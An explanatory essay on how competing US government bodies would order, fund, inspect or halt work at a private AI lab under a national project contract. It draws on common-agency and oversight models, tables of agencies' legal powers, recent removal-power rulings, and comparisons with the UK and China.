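# Rival government bodies overseeing a contracted national AI project

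## Why a government is several clients and not one

In a national AI project, private labs work under contract to build advanced artificial intelligence, and a state directs the work or pays for most of it. Overseeing such a project means having the power to order, fund, inspect, change or stop the work. In the United States, no single body holds all of those powers. The president directs the executive branch, a department signs and manages the contract, intelligence agencies guard much of the secret information, Congress appropriates the money, and the courts decide whether any of them has broken the law. All of them can deal with the same lab in the same month, and they often want different things from it.

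Economists and political scientists study such relations in terms of principals and agents. They developed this vocabulary for firms, insurers and regulators, long before anyone applied it to AI labs.

### Principals and agents

A homeowner who hires a builder to put in a bathroom is a principal, a person or body that has someone else do work and has some power over how it is done. The builder is the agent, the party that does the work and knows more about it than the principal does. Some of that extra knowledge exists before anyone signs anything, such as what the pipes really cost and whether the crew has ever tiled a wet room. Economists call this hidden information. Once work begins, there is also hidden action, because the homeowner cannot watch all day and cannot tell from the finished tiles whether anybody waterproofed the wall behind them. Homeowners protect themselves by collecting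 rival quotes, paying in stages or hiring a surveyor. These measures take money or time, and a builder who knows when the surveyor is coming can still be careless on other days.

An AI lab under government contract has the same advantages on a larger scale. Its staff know what an unreleased model can do, how close the next one is and how often internal tests have gone wrong. The officials who pay for the work learn most of this from the lab. They also have trouble checking how many engineers the lab assigned to safety testing, or whether it used state-funded computing time for a commercial product.

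Suppose the house belongs to a couple who disagree about nearly everything. If they settle their arguments and hand the builder one list, the builder still has a single client. The list may be late and may be a poor compromise, but it comes with one payment. But the builder may also have to satisfy the bank, which releases the loan in stages and cares about resale value, and the city inspector, who can halt the work and cares about the wiring code. Neither helped write the list, and each gives the builder separate reasons to do things a particular way, so the builder has to work out whom to please and in what order. This arrangement, in which several principals each give one agent their own incentives without first agreeing on them, is called common agency.

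The couple who hired the builder settle their own disagreement before he hears of it, but any disagreement among the couple, the bank and the inspector is settled, if at all, by what the builder does. When the couple complain about a delay, the builder can also blame the inspector, and they may have no easy way to check.

A government contains both arrangements. A congressional committee votes before it acts, and the White House holds meetings to turn the views of a dozen agencies into one instruction. But Congress, the president and the courts have no meeting where they agree on one instruction, and an agency that loses the argument at the White House keeps its own budget, inspectors and contacts at the lab. Common agency, which economists have modeled formally, therefore describes the government as a whole better, even though some parts of it behave like the couple.

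### National AI projects in December 2026

The US government already buys a lot of AI from private labs. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though its relationship with Anthropic broke down in an open dispute in 2026. Intelligence agencies use the labs' models too. Under these contracts the state is a large customer that pays for access and adaptation, while the labs decide what to build next and pay for most of it with commercial revenue and investors' money.

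The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, comes closer. The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as an effort of 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The Energy Department manages the work as the host department. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), updated since the launch, describes joining the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI capabilities into a single system.

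Funding grew quickly. In March 2026 the department invited proposals in 21 areas and offered about $294 million, the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts reported. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion across 278 projects by July. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year total at 297 projects.

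Those 297 projects are also why Genesis should not be called a full national AI project. The state directs and funds it, but its purpose is to apply AI to physics, energy and manufacturing. No lab has a contract under it to build the country's most advanced general system. Still, Genesis already shows some of the friction that a larger project would meet. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it, disputed reports in his interview with Zhang that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission. The Energy Department does not have the final say over those funds, because Congress appropriates them.

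In the autumn of 2026 the administration added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. "Super Intelligence" here means AI of every kind, not only systems far beyond human ability, because an executive order that the White House unveiled on September 29 replaced "artificial intelligence" with that phrase throughout the executive branch. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) lists four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members.

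ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump giving the Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government." Coordinating is far from building, so the Force is better evidence of differing aims within the government than of a project. A spy chief, a trade regulator, a defense official and a personnel director would not need a joint body if their offices already wanted the same thing. None of the listed members represents Congress or the courts.

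Several other moves in 2026 gave the government more influence over the labs without putting it in charge of their work. A June order asked companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The same week, Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). In September the big technology companies signed up to a White House accord, and the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

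By early December 2026, the US government had announced nothing that appears closer to a full national project than Genesis. A secret project would not be announced, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Many people want a national AI project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites that call and plans for the case in which the government acts on it. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public ownership for the opposite reason, to take a dangerous technology away from its billionaire owners.

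The commission belongs to the legislative branch and can only recommend, as the web page for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) explains, so its call is not the position of the government as a whole. Others in the same branch disagree with it. On September 23, 2026, six days before the White House celebrated "Super Intelligence," Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. The conflict is a little less direct than the headlines suggest, since the two legislators meant one type of AI and the White House meant all of it, and two legislators don't represent the view of Congress as a whole. Still, a lab that read both announcements would have had good reason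 to wonder what "the government" wanted.

### The case for one state-led project

One argument for merging AI labs into a single project is that labs competing to be first have a reason to skimp on safety work that slows them down, and merging them weakens that reason. Pooled computing power might also give the United States a longer lead over China, which would leave time to slow down or pause once systems reach roughly human level, when safety work may matter most. A single project could also reduce the risk of theft, because foreign spies would have fewer security systems to attack and the project could use the government's strongest protection for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

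Davidson and Hadshar examine this argument in an essay on whether to centralize Western AGI development. They call the overall effect very unclear but guess that centralizing would be net bad. They argue that teams inside one project can still race each other, while regulation could restrain separate labs and competition sometimes pushes companies to outdo one another on safety. China might also respond to a merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the model weights. Their largest worry is concentrated power. With no rival project of similar ability, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose abuses, and a small group could find it easier to seize control permanently. They reason from mechanisms rather than cases, so their conclusion is only as reliable as their assumptions about how the actors behave.

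One of those actors is the US government, which this debate usually treats as a single actor. The argument is roughly that a lone project feels less pressure to hurry and the government controls it, so the government can slow it down when the danger rises. That conclusion holds only if the government has one aim and gives one instruction. Davidson and Hadshar criticize the plan but make the same assumption. They expect fewer projects to mean closer integration with the government, partly because official attention is limited and there is only one president, and they propose checks on the project's ties to the state as though the state were a single party. They fear a coup, so they hardly think the state is safe, but they treat it as a unit until the coup happens.

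Divisions within the government matter most when deciding whether to pause the project. Suppose safety staff report an alarming new ability. The host department might want to stop and test, while an intelligence agency wants to press on because it believes a foreign rival is three months behind. A congressional committee that hears about it late might threaten next year's funding. Having several principals makes a pause easier to get than having one if any of them can halt the work alone, but harder if all must consent or if the agency in a hurry can quietly keep the lab working. The single-project argument doesn't resolve this because it leaves "the government" undefined.

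A published plan for central direction has the same trouble on paper. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from January 2025, asks for "decisive, affordable, and unified action" and takes the Manhattan Project as its model. It then hands out the authority in pieces:

- The president's AI czar would oversee a large AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, and a general would lead it.
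- A six-month steering committee of scientists and technologists would report directly to the president and launch several Manhattan-style programs at once.
- A small team of technology strategists would report to the vice president's office.
- The National Security Council would prepare options for attacking other countries' AGI systems and protecting American ones.

The lines of authority meet again only at the president, who has little time to settle disputes between a czar and a general. The general also has superiors in the Pentagon. The memo gives Congress no part in running the programs, although they would need its money, and it leaves the division of roles between government and private labs to be clarified. These problems don't make it a bad plan, but they do suggest that even people who set out to unify the work end up creating more principals.

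Defenders of a single project can fairly point out that the president can give orders within the executive branch, and the president's formal powers over industry are broad. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires, and might let it monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training, but that such measures are contested in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Presidential authority is limited in smaller matters too. Trump could rename AI throughout the executive branch by order, but Gulf News reports that the order had to keep the existing statutory definition for the time being and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress to consider.

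Among the planners, Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to deliberately giving the lab a second principal. She wants Congress to create an expert board with binding power to approve or refuse key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. The board would be a real check, but the lab would then answer to both the board and the executive, which may disagree at a critical moment.

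If a government does not act as a single client, one question for anyone who sets up or judges a national AI project is how rivalry among government bodies affects their control over it. Several overseers may catch more problems than one would, or each may leave oversight to the others, and their orders may cancel each other out.

Another question is whether the lab can exploit the rivalry between government bodies. A lab does this when it uses one body's support to escape or weaken another's control. But honest conduct can look the same from outside. A lab that takes a dispute to court or answers a senator's questions may only be obeying the law.

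The last question is whether a faction could take over the project. Faction capture means that a group inside the state controls the project and the other principals can no longer see, correct or remove that group. Such a group could hold the contract, the security clearances and the access to the models without publicly breaking with the government, and still sign its letters in the government's name.

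## Listing which bodies can order, pay for, inspect or stop the work

Answering any of those questions starts with a table of each government body's powers. Each row records whether a body can order work from the lab, pay for it, inspect it and stop it, along with the legal authority for each power, how fast the body can use it and who can overrule it. The table is a better guide than an organization chart, because the body at the top of the chart may be unable to pay for anything, and the chart may leave out a body that can halt the work with one letter.

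The list is easiest to start from the contract, with whoever signs it and whoever funds it. Next comes every body that can refuse a permit, clearance or test that the work needs, which may include some that nobody had in mind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Why Interagency Policy Coordination Efforts Frequently Fail (And How To Fix Them)* gives the example of a company that wants to observe the Earth from orbit. The company needs one agency's approval for the launch, another's for its radio spectrum and a third's for the observing itself, and the three may work to different timetables.

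The column for legal authority needs the most care. If nobody can name a statute, a constitutional clause or a contract term behind a power, the body holds that power only with others' consent and can lose it. Much of the government's early access to frontier models depends on such consent. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June order that asks labs for that access, expressly creates no licensing requirement, so a lab can decline. But the order also has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered." Labs cannot opt out of this test and may never learn the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The NSA's entry under "see" should therefore read "can assess models without the lab's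 consent but needs consent for early access."

The list needs separate entries for how quickly a body can announce a decision and how quickly that decision takes effect. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to cease all use of Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth allowed the Pentagon six months to switch, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that more than six months later the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other suppliers and hoped to finish by October. A federal court in California acted faster. Anthropic sued there on March 9 and had an order blocking the president's directive by March 26. Final judgments take much longer. In October,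 17 former officials were still asking an appeals court in Washington to reconsider its decision in the companion case, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026).

### The table for the United States

| Body | Order work | Pay | See | Stop, and how fast | Legal authority | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | Through departments; companies directly under the Defense Production Act | No; proposes the budget | Whatever the departments hold | Yes; a day to announce, months to carry out | Article II of the Constitution; Defense Production Act | Courts; Congress by law |
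| Office of Management and Budget | No; writes rules for agencies | Releases appropriated money in installments | Agencies' spending plans | Can delay money, within limits; weeks | 31 U.S.C. 1512–1513; Impoundment Control Act of 1974 sets the limits | President; Congress; courts |
| Pentagon | Yes, by contract | Yes | What the contract allows | Can end the contract or exclude the supplier; days to months | 10 U.S.C. 4021–4022 for research agreements; 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 for exclusion | President; courts; Congress by law |
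| Intelligence agencies | Yes, by contract | Yes, mostly from classified budgets | What the contract allows, plus their own tests | Can end their contracts and cut off secret data; days to months | National Security Act of 1947; CIA Act of 1949 | President; defense secretary for agencies inside the Pentagon |
| Commerce | No | Very little | Tests models by agreement | Exports only; at once, by letter | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; 15 U.S.C. 278h-1 for AI standards | President; courts in narrow cases |
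| Energy | Yes, by contract | Yes | Work at its own sites, and what the contract allows | Can end the contract or access to its supercomputers; days to months | Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977; Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | President; courts; Congress by law |
| Congressional committees | No; that takes a law | Congress as a whole does | Hearings and subpoenas | Can press to cut next year's money; months | Article I, sections 8 and 9 | The full chamber; president's veto; courts |
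| Courts | Only as a remedy in a case | No | The evidence in the case | Can block an unlawful act; weeks | Article III; Administrative Procedure Act | Higher courts; Congress by changing the law |

The president has less direct control over contracts than the president's row suggests, because agencies sign them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy. Under that policy, no vendor may be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on. The same officials may grant exceptions of up to a year. They must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum gives those advisers no veto. One agency could therefore end its contract with a lab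 while another keeps its own under an exception, and both would be following the president's instructions.

The budget office, known as OMB, never deals with the lab directly but can leave the project short of money or slow it down. It also affects what Congress hears. According to the Federation's memo, the executive branch is expected to present a single position on budget matters, and OMB often vets agencies' replies to congressional requests. If Congress asks the host department what a safer version of the project would cost, the reply may not include a figure.

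Two of the rows overlap because the NSA is an intelligence agency that belongs to the Pentagon. Gibson (2017) reports in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* that half of the intelligence agencies belonged to the Pentagon, which received as much as 80 percent of the intelligence budget. An agency like the NSA should have its own row that lists both the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence as its superiors.

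Commerce can immediately forbid the export of a model or chip, and the export control statute shields most such decisions from ordinary court review. Its power to test models is weaker because it depends on agreements with the labs. The June order did not strengthen its position, since the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the new testing process and Commerce is only consulted.

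Congress's ability to inspect the work changed on November 20, 2026, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers. Higham (2026) reported in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that a new executive order requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, or risk losing their contracts. Wakeman (2026) described the White House's new role as "gatekeeper" in *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*. Congress still has its constitutional subpoena power, but a lab that receives a subpoena now has a reason to contact the White House before responding.

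Bills don't belong in the table until they pass. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed that the defense secretary create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The proposal suggests that some senators think the Pentagon sees too little under its current contracts.

### Choosing the host department

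Suppose Congress pays for one contract under which a private lab trains a general AI system in a government data center. Congress has no standing committee for AI. Its committees are organized around departments and budgets, so the choice of host department determines which members will oversee the project. That choice also determines which secrecy and purchasing rules apply.

If the Department of Energy hosts the project, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee and the House committees on Science and on Energy and Commerce will oversee it. The energy and water subcommittees of the two appropriations committees write its budget. These committees do much of their work in public. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, but that rule would apply to a general AI system only if someone used it on weapons design. Otherwise, the ordinary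 classification rules apply. The contract would follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules, and Energy's own supplement. There may also be a second contractor between the department and the project, since universities and companies run nearly all of the department's national laboratories.

If the Pentagon ran the same project, the Armed Services committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees would oversee it. The Armed Services committees write a defense policy bill every year, so they could regularly change the project's rules. But the Pentagon could also make the project a special access program, which has tighter secrecy than its classification level alone requires, and then report on it only to the defense committees. If the defense secretary waived the normal reports, only the chair and the senior minority member of each of those committees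 would be told about it. The Pentagon's purchasing rules are also looser. Under 10 U.S.C. 4022, it can sign a prototype agreement outside most of the standard purchasing rules and, if the prototype succeeds, move to production without a new competition. This would suit a lab that wants to move quickly, but it leaves more of the government's inspection rights to negotiation.

If an intelligence agency hosted the project, the House and Senate intelligence committees would help oversee it, mostly in closed session. The defense appropriations subcommittees would still handle most of the money, because so much of the intelligence budget is part of the Pentagon's. If the host were the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the CIA Act of 1949 would let its director account for some confidential spending with only a signed certificate. Lab employees could not discuss the work with officials at Commerce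 or Energy who lacked the right clearance, and those officials might not know that the work existed.

The Department of Energy seems the best default for anyone whose main worry is whether outsiders can see the project. It already runs supercomputers and guards secrets, and it has done something similar before. The order that launched the Genesis Mission, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and traces the department's foundation to that project. Energy is not neutral, since it also builds nuclear warheads, but it would probably not be the main user of a general AI system. The Pentagon would be both buyer and user, so it would have an interest in accepting a system it wanted to deploy. The strongest argument for the Pentagon is that it can sign large contracts quickly.

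The advantage can disappear, though. Energy can create its own special access programs. The Economy Act also lets another agency pay Energy to do work for it, so the Pentagon could fund a project that Energy hosts, and the defense committees would then control the money. The table should list the host and the payer separately whenever they differ.

### Who can dismiss whom

The eight rows in the table represent fewer than eight independent checks. If one person can dismiss the heads of several bodies, those bodies count as one check whenever that person cares enough to use the power. Presidents have long been able to dismiss the heads of the Pentagon, Energy, Commerce, OMB and the CIA at will. Gibson notes that the president can also dismiss the FBI director at any time, despite the director's ten-year term.

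Until recently Congress could avoid this by giving a power to a commission whose members the president could remove only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved that design for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and Congress came to use it for dozens of agencies.

The Supreme Court began to question *Humphrey's Executor* in the 1980s and narrowed its reach in several cases from 2010 on. In 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court let the president keep a member of the National Labor Relations Board out of office while her case continued, because the board probably exercised "considerable executive power." On June 29, 2026, it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must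 be able to remove at will the officers who use this power on the president's behalf. Writing binding rules, judging cases inside an agency and suing companies in the government's name count as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of commissions at will.

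The Court made one exception on the same day, holding by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress may protect the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removal, and a court can keep the governor in office while the case goes on. The majority relied on the history of the national banks that early Congresses set up. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far and suggests that the justices might look for founding-era precedents in later cases, though it is hard to think of one for AI.

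These rulings weaken Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a national AI project, in which an expert board would approve or refuse steps such as training a new model. The board would be giving binding orders to a private company, which looks like executive power, so the president could probably dismiss any member who refused to approve a step. The rulings also make the leadership of the Super Intelligence Force less independent. The FTC chairman was the only one of its four leaders whose office had legal protection from dismissal, and now the president can dismiss all four at will.

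The Senate can still refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress can require by statute that a board have a quorum or a supermajority before it acts. The effect of a quorum rule depends on whether the lab needs the board's approval to train a model. If it does, a president who dismisses too many members for the board to reach a quorum halts the project. But if the lab may proceed unless the board objects, the same dismissals leave the board unable to stop the training.

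*Slaughter* left open whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers," the lower-ranking officials whom department heads appoint, and the status of judges on specialized courts outside Article III. One of these courts, the Court of Federal Claims, hears contractors' claims for money against the government, so some courts in the "courts" row may be less independent than they look. The position of the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is more secure because the law leaves the removal of its head to Congress.

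In the United States, the president's removal power makes the first six rows of the table count as one principal in a serious confrontation. Congress and the courts bring the total to three. On an ordinary day there are still eight or more, because a president has to hear about a disagreement before settling it, and firing a cabinet member means a fight in the Senate over the replacement. The Federation's memo quotes a former official's view that "agencies will do anything to protect their ability to make an independent decision." An overseer should use the larger count to predict daily friction and the smaller one to judge who could stop the project against the president's wishes.

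### The United Kingdom and China

In a parliamentary state the executive and the legislature are harder to separate. The British prime minister chooses and dismisses ministers, much as a president does, but normally also leads the majority in the House of Commons, which votes on the government's spending. A Commons committee can embarrass a minister over an AI contract, but the Commons is unlikely to cut off the money while the majority holds together. It can, however, bring down the whole government for any reason with a single vote of no confidence, which Congress cannot do to a president.

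Several British rows would need different entries. The Treasury is stronger than OMB in one respect, because departments need its consent for unusual or contentious spending, and a first national AI project would surely qualify. The Intelligence and Security Committee would oversee secret work under the Justice and Security Act 2013. Parliament appoints its members, but only from the prime minister's nominees, and ministers can withhold sensitive information from the committee. Judges can rule that a minister acted unlawfully, but they cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so a government with a solid majority can change the law after losing a case. Few bodies count as fully separate under the removal test apart from the courts and the National Audit Office, whose head can be removed only at the request of both houses of Parliament.

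The table for China needs an extra column for the Communist Party body above each ministry. If it listed only the ministries, the "who can overrule it" column would be wrong in almost every row. The Ministry of Science and Technology has been the working office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission since 2023. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services, is also the office of a Party commission. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which has a Party version and a state version with the same members.

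The legal column also means less in China. Formally, the National People's Congress approves the budget and appoints the premier, and the courts judge cases, but the Party leadership controls senior appointments in all of these bodies. The state can make demands of a lab without a contract, because the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organization to assist intelligence work. By the removal test, China has a single principal. Ministries, provinces and the military still compete for money and computing power, and a city government may invest in a lab that a ministry regulates. But no court or legislature could take the lab's side against the Party leadership.

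## Predicting how rivalry changes what a contractor does

Supervision of a lab does not grow in proportion to the number of its principals, because extra principals can dilute the lab's rewards, leave inspections to one another, or block one another's corrections. Economists and political scientists have modeled these problems, using different assumptions for each. Someone who knows which assumptions hold for a contract can predict which problem to look for.

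### Rewards that shrink as principals multiply

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several principals who share one agent and cannot observe its actions. Each principal announces what it will pay for every possible result, and the agent does whatever suits it best given the combined offers. When the agent decides only how hard to work, the principals usually get less effort than they would if they acted together, because each weighs its own share of the benefit against the full cost of getting the agent to do more.

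A simpler version shows how large the loss can be. The following calculation adapts one from *Incentives for Effort* (2009), lecture notes for a Princeton course that the economist Avinash Dixit taught.

Suppose a lab's measured output is its effort, x, plus random noise with variance σ². Effort costs the lab cx²/2. The lab receives a fixed fee plus s, the slope of its reward, for every unit of measured output. One more unit of effort earns the lab s and costs it cx, so it works harder until x = s/c. The lab also dislikes uncertain income. If r measures that dislike, the noise costs it the equivalent of rs²σ²/2.

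A single principal gains b from each unit of output. It sets the fixed fee just high enough for the lab to accept, which means that it ends up covering the lab's effort and risk. It therefore chooses the slope that maximizes

bs/c − s²/(2c) − rs²σ²/2

and the answer is s = b/(1 + r·c·σ²).

Now divide the same benefit among n principals. Principal i gains bᵢ per unit and offers its own slope sᵢ, while the lab responds only to the total, s. Principal i can lower its fixed fee by whatever the lab earns from the others. So it maximizes (bᵢ + s − sᵢ)x minus the lab's effort and risk costs, and treats the others' offers, s − sᵢ, as given. Its best choice satisfies bᵢ − sᵢ = r·c·σ²·s. Every principal offers less than its own benefit, and each cuts its offer by the full risk term instead of a share of it. Adding the n equations gives b − s = n·r·c·σ²·s, or

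s = b/(1 + n·r·c·σ²).

With b = 1 and r·c·σ² = 0.5, the slope is 0.67 for one principal, 0.5 for two and 0.33 for four. Effort falls in proportion, so the lab works half as hard under four principals as under one. The output is worth as much to the government as before, but more offices share the benefit.

In Dixit's own version, each principal cares about a different result. Suppose the Pentagon values fast delivery and a congressional committee values safety testing. With the same numbers, the Pentagon offers a slope of 0.75 for speed, more than the 0.67 the two would choose together. But the committee sets a slope of −0.25 on speed, which leaves the lab with 0.5, and the Pentagon does the same to safety testing. Each penalizes the other's result because a lab that puts less effort into that result will accept a smaller fee. The penalty could be a fine, or a program office might count weeks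 of testing against the lab when its contract comes up for renewal.

A weaker reward for one task can be better when tasks compete for the same effort, as speed and safety testing often do. In one such case from the notes, with c = 1, effort on safety equals the reward for safety minus half the reward for speed, all divided by 0.75. If the rewards are 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for speed, safety effort is 0.13. Cutting the speed reward to 0.4 doubles safety effort to 0.27. Someone who worries mainly about haste might therefore welcome a quarrel between overseers that weakens the reward for speed, provided it leaves the reward for safety intact.

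The loss disappears if the lab is indifferent to risk or if the principals can measure its work without noise. Bernheim and Whinston prove a more general result for an agent indifferent to risk. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman show in *Common Agency and Coordination* that competing principals can still reach an efficient outcome when information is complete. Better measurement can therefore make up for a divided government. In the example, cutting the noise variance to a quarter of its original value brings the slope for four principals back to 0.67.

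Two other remedies change who may deal with the lab. Bernheim and Whinston suggest an intermediary that collects the principals' offers and then makes the agent a single offer. A host department could do this job if the other agencies paid it and it alone rewarded the lab. The second remedy is a "principals' principal," who pays or charges the principals according to the results but never deals with the agent. The budget office, OMB, comes closest to that position in the US government. The intermediary works only if the other agencies cannot deal with the lab themselves, and one senior official who contacts the lab's chief executive directly may be enough to undo it.

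Dixit's notes consider a lighter rule that bars each principal from rewarding or punishing results that belong to another. It would restore the full 0.67, but Dixit doubts that anyone can keep political bodies that separate. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes monitoring the agent only in certain circumstances, so that the agent comes to see its tasks as complementary. That scheme depends on the agent's risk aversion falling fast enough as it gets richer, which is hard to check for a lab.

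### Inspections that everyone leaves to someone else

Control can fail even when the principals are not rivals. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two principals who want the same project done cheaply and an agent who alone knows how much of the cost it could have avoided. Before setting the agent's rewards, each principal can pay for an audit that may reveal that amount, and both principals see whatever either audit finds. Public hearings in Congress come close to this, because a House committee cannot keep the testimony from the Senate.

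A successful audit lets the two principals get the same effort from the agent as a single well-informed principal would. Without a successful audit, they get less effort than a single principal who knows equally little. So they need audits more than a single principal does, but they may buy fewer.

Suppose an audit of a lab is certain to succeed, costs $15 million and is worth $10 million to each of two bodies. Together they would gain $5 million from it, but neither will pay $15 million for a $10 million benefit, so no audit takes place. Gailmard finds this failure only at intermediate costs. Either body would pay for a $5 million audit alone, and a $25 million audit would cost more than the $20 million it is worth to both.

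Even the $5 million audit may not happen if nobody has settled who will do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of n bodies gains V if at least one of them does the audit, and any body that does it pays C. Each would rather let another body pay. In the equilibrium where all of them behave alike, each skips the audit with probability q, and auditing and waiting must have the same expected payoff. Auditing yields V − C for certain. Waiting yields V unless all n − 1 others also skip the audit, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Setting the two payoffs equal gives qⁿ⁻¹ = C/V. The chance that nobody audits is qⁿ, or (C/V) raised to the power n/(n − 1).

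If the audit costs half what it is worth to each body, a lone overseer always does it. The table adds the reward slopes from the earlier example.

| Number of bodies | Reward slope | Chance that a given body audits | Chance that nobody audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Most of the damage comes from adding the first few bodies, and the last column never rises above one half. The volunteer's dilemma also has better equilibria, in which one body always audits and the rest rely on it. Gailmard assumes that his principals find the best available equilibrium, so his results are somewhat optimistic.

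One of those results is that better auditing tools can make oversight worse. Suppose a successful audit by either of two bodies is worth 100 to each of them, an attempt costs 20, and each attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time. A second audit raises the chance of success from 70 to 91 percent, which is worth 21 to the body that pays for it, so both bodies audit. If a better method raises each attempt's success rate to 75 percent, a second audit adds only 18.75, which is less than it costs, so one body stops. The chance that at least one audit succeeds then drops from 91 to 75 percent, and the two bodies' combined net benefit falls from 142 to 130.

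In Gailmard's model, creating special oversight committees can also make the problem worse. An ordinary committee gets something of its own from an investigation, such as press coverage or material for a bill. A body that only does oversight produces mostly information that everyone shares, so it has less incentive to investigate. This is a reason to give inspectors public credit for what they find. A more direct solution is a statute or contract that names the body responsible for each inspection and sets a date. If an inspection costs more than it is worth to any single body, the others also have to help pay for it.

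Gibson offers a possible case from intelligence oversight. Judges on the secret surveillance court complained that officials had misrepresented NSA programs to them, but the Justice Department's ethics office did not investigate. Gibson wonders whether the office trusted other overseers to investigate, but limited staff or deference to the NSA would explain its inaction equally well.

### Choices that principals cannot agree to reverse

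Overseers who know exactly what the lab is doing may still be unable to change it. *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott 1996) is the usual reference for the idea that an agency can adopt any policy its overseers cannot agree to overturn. *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action Problems* (Napolio 2025) uses a simple version in which an agency and several committees each have a preferred policy on a line and like other policies less the farther they are from it.

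Suppose the pace of an AI project runs from 0, the most cautious, to 100, the fastest. Congress prefers 30, the Pentagon 60 and the White House 80, and all three must agree to change what the lab does. The lab prefers 75 and starts there. It stays there because the White House would block any slower pace and Congress any faster one. The three would also be unable to agree on a change if the lab had chosen any other pace from 30 to 80. If it had chosen 95, they would agree to slow it down, because all three prefer 80 to 95.

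In this model, the lab's safe range is 50 points wide, and its width depends on how far apart the most extreme principals are. Adding a fourth body at 50 would not change the range, but adding one at 95 would stretch it to 30–95. Every extra principal weakens control in the other two models, but in this one a new principal may do no harm.

The political scientist Barry Weingast, whom Gibson quotes, makes the same point about legislation. Congress cannot pass a law to correct an agency's move as long as the move benefits the House, the Senate or the president. Weingast worries that the agency then chooses which of them to please.

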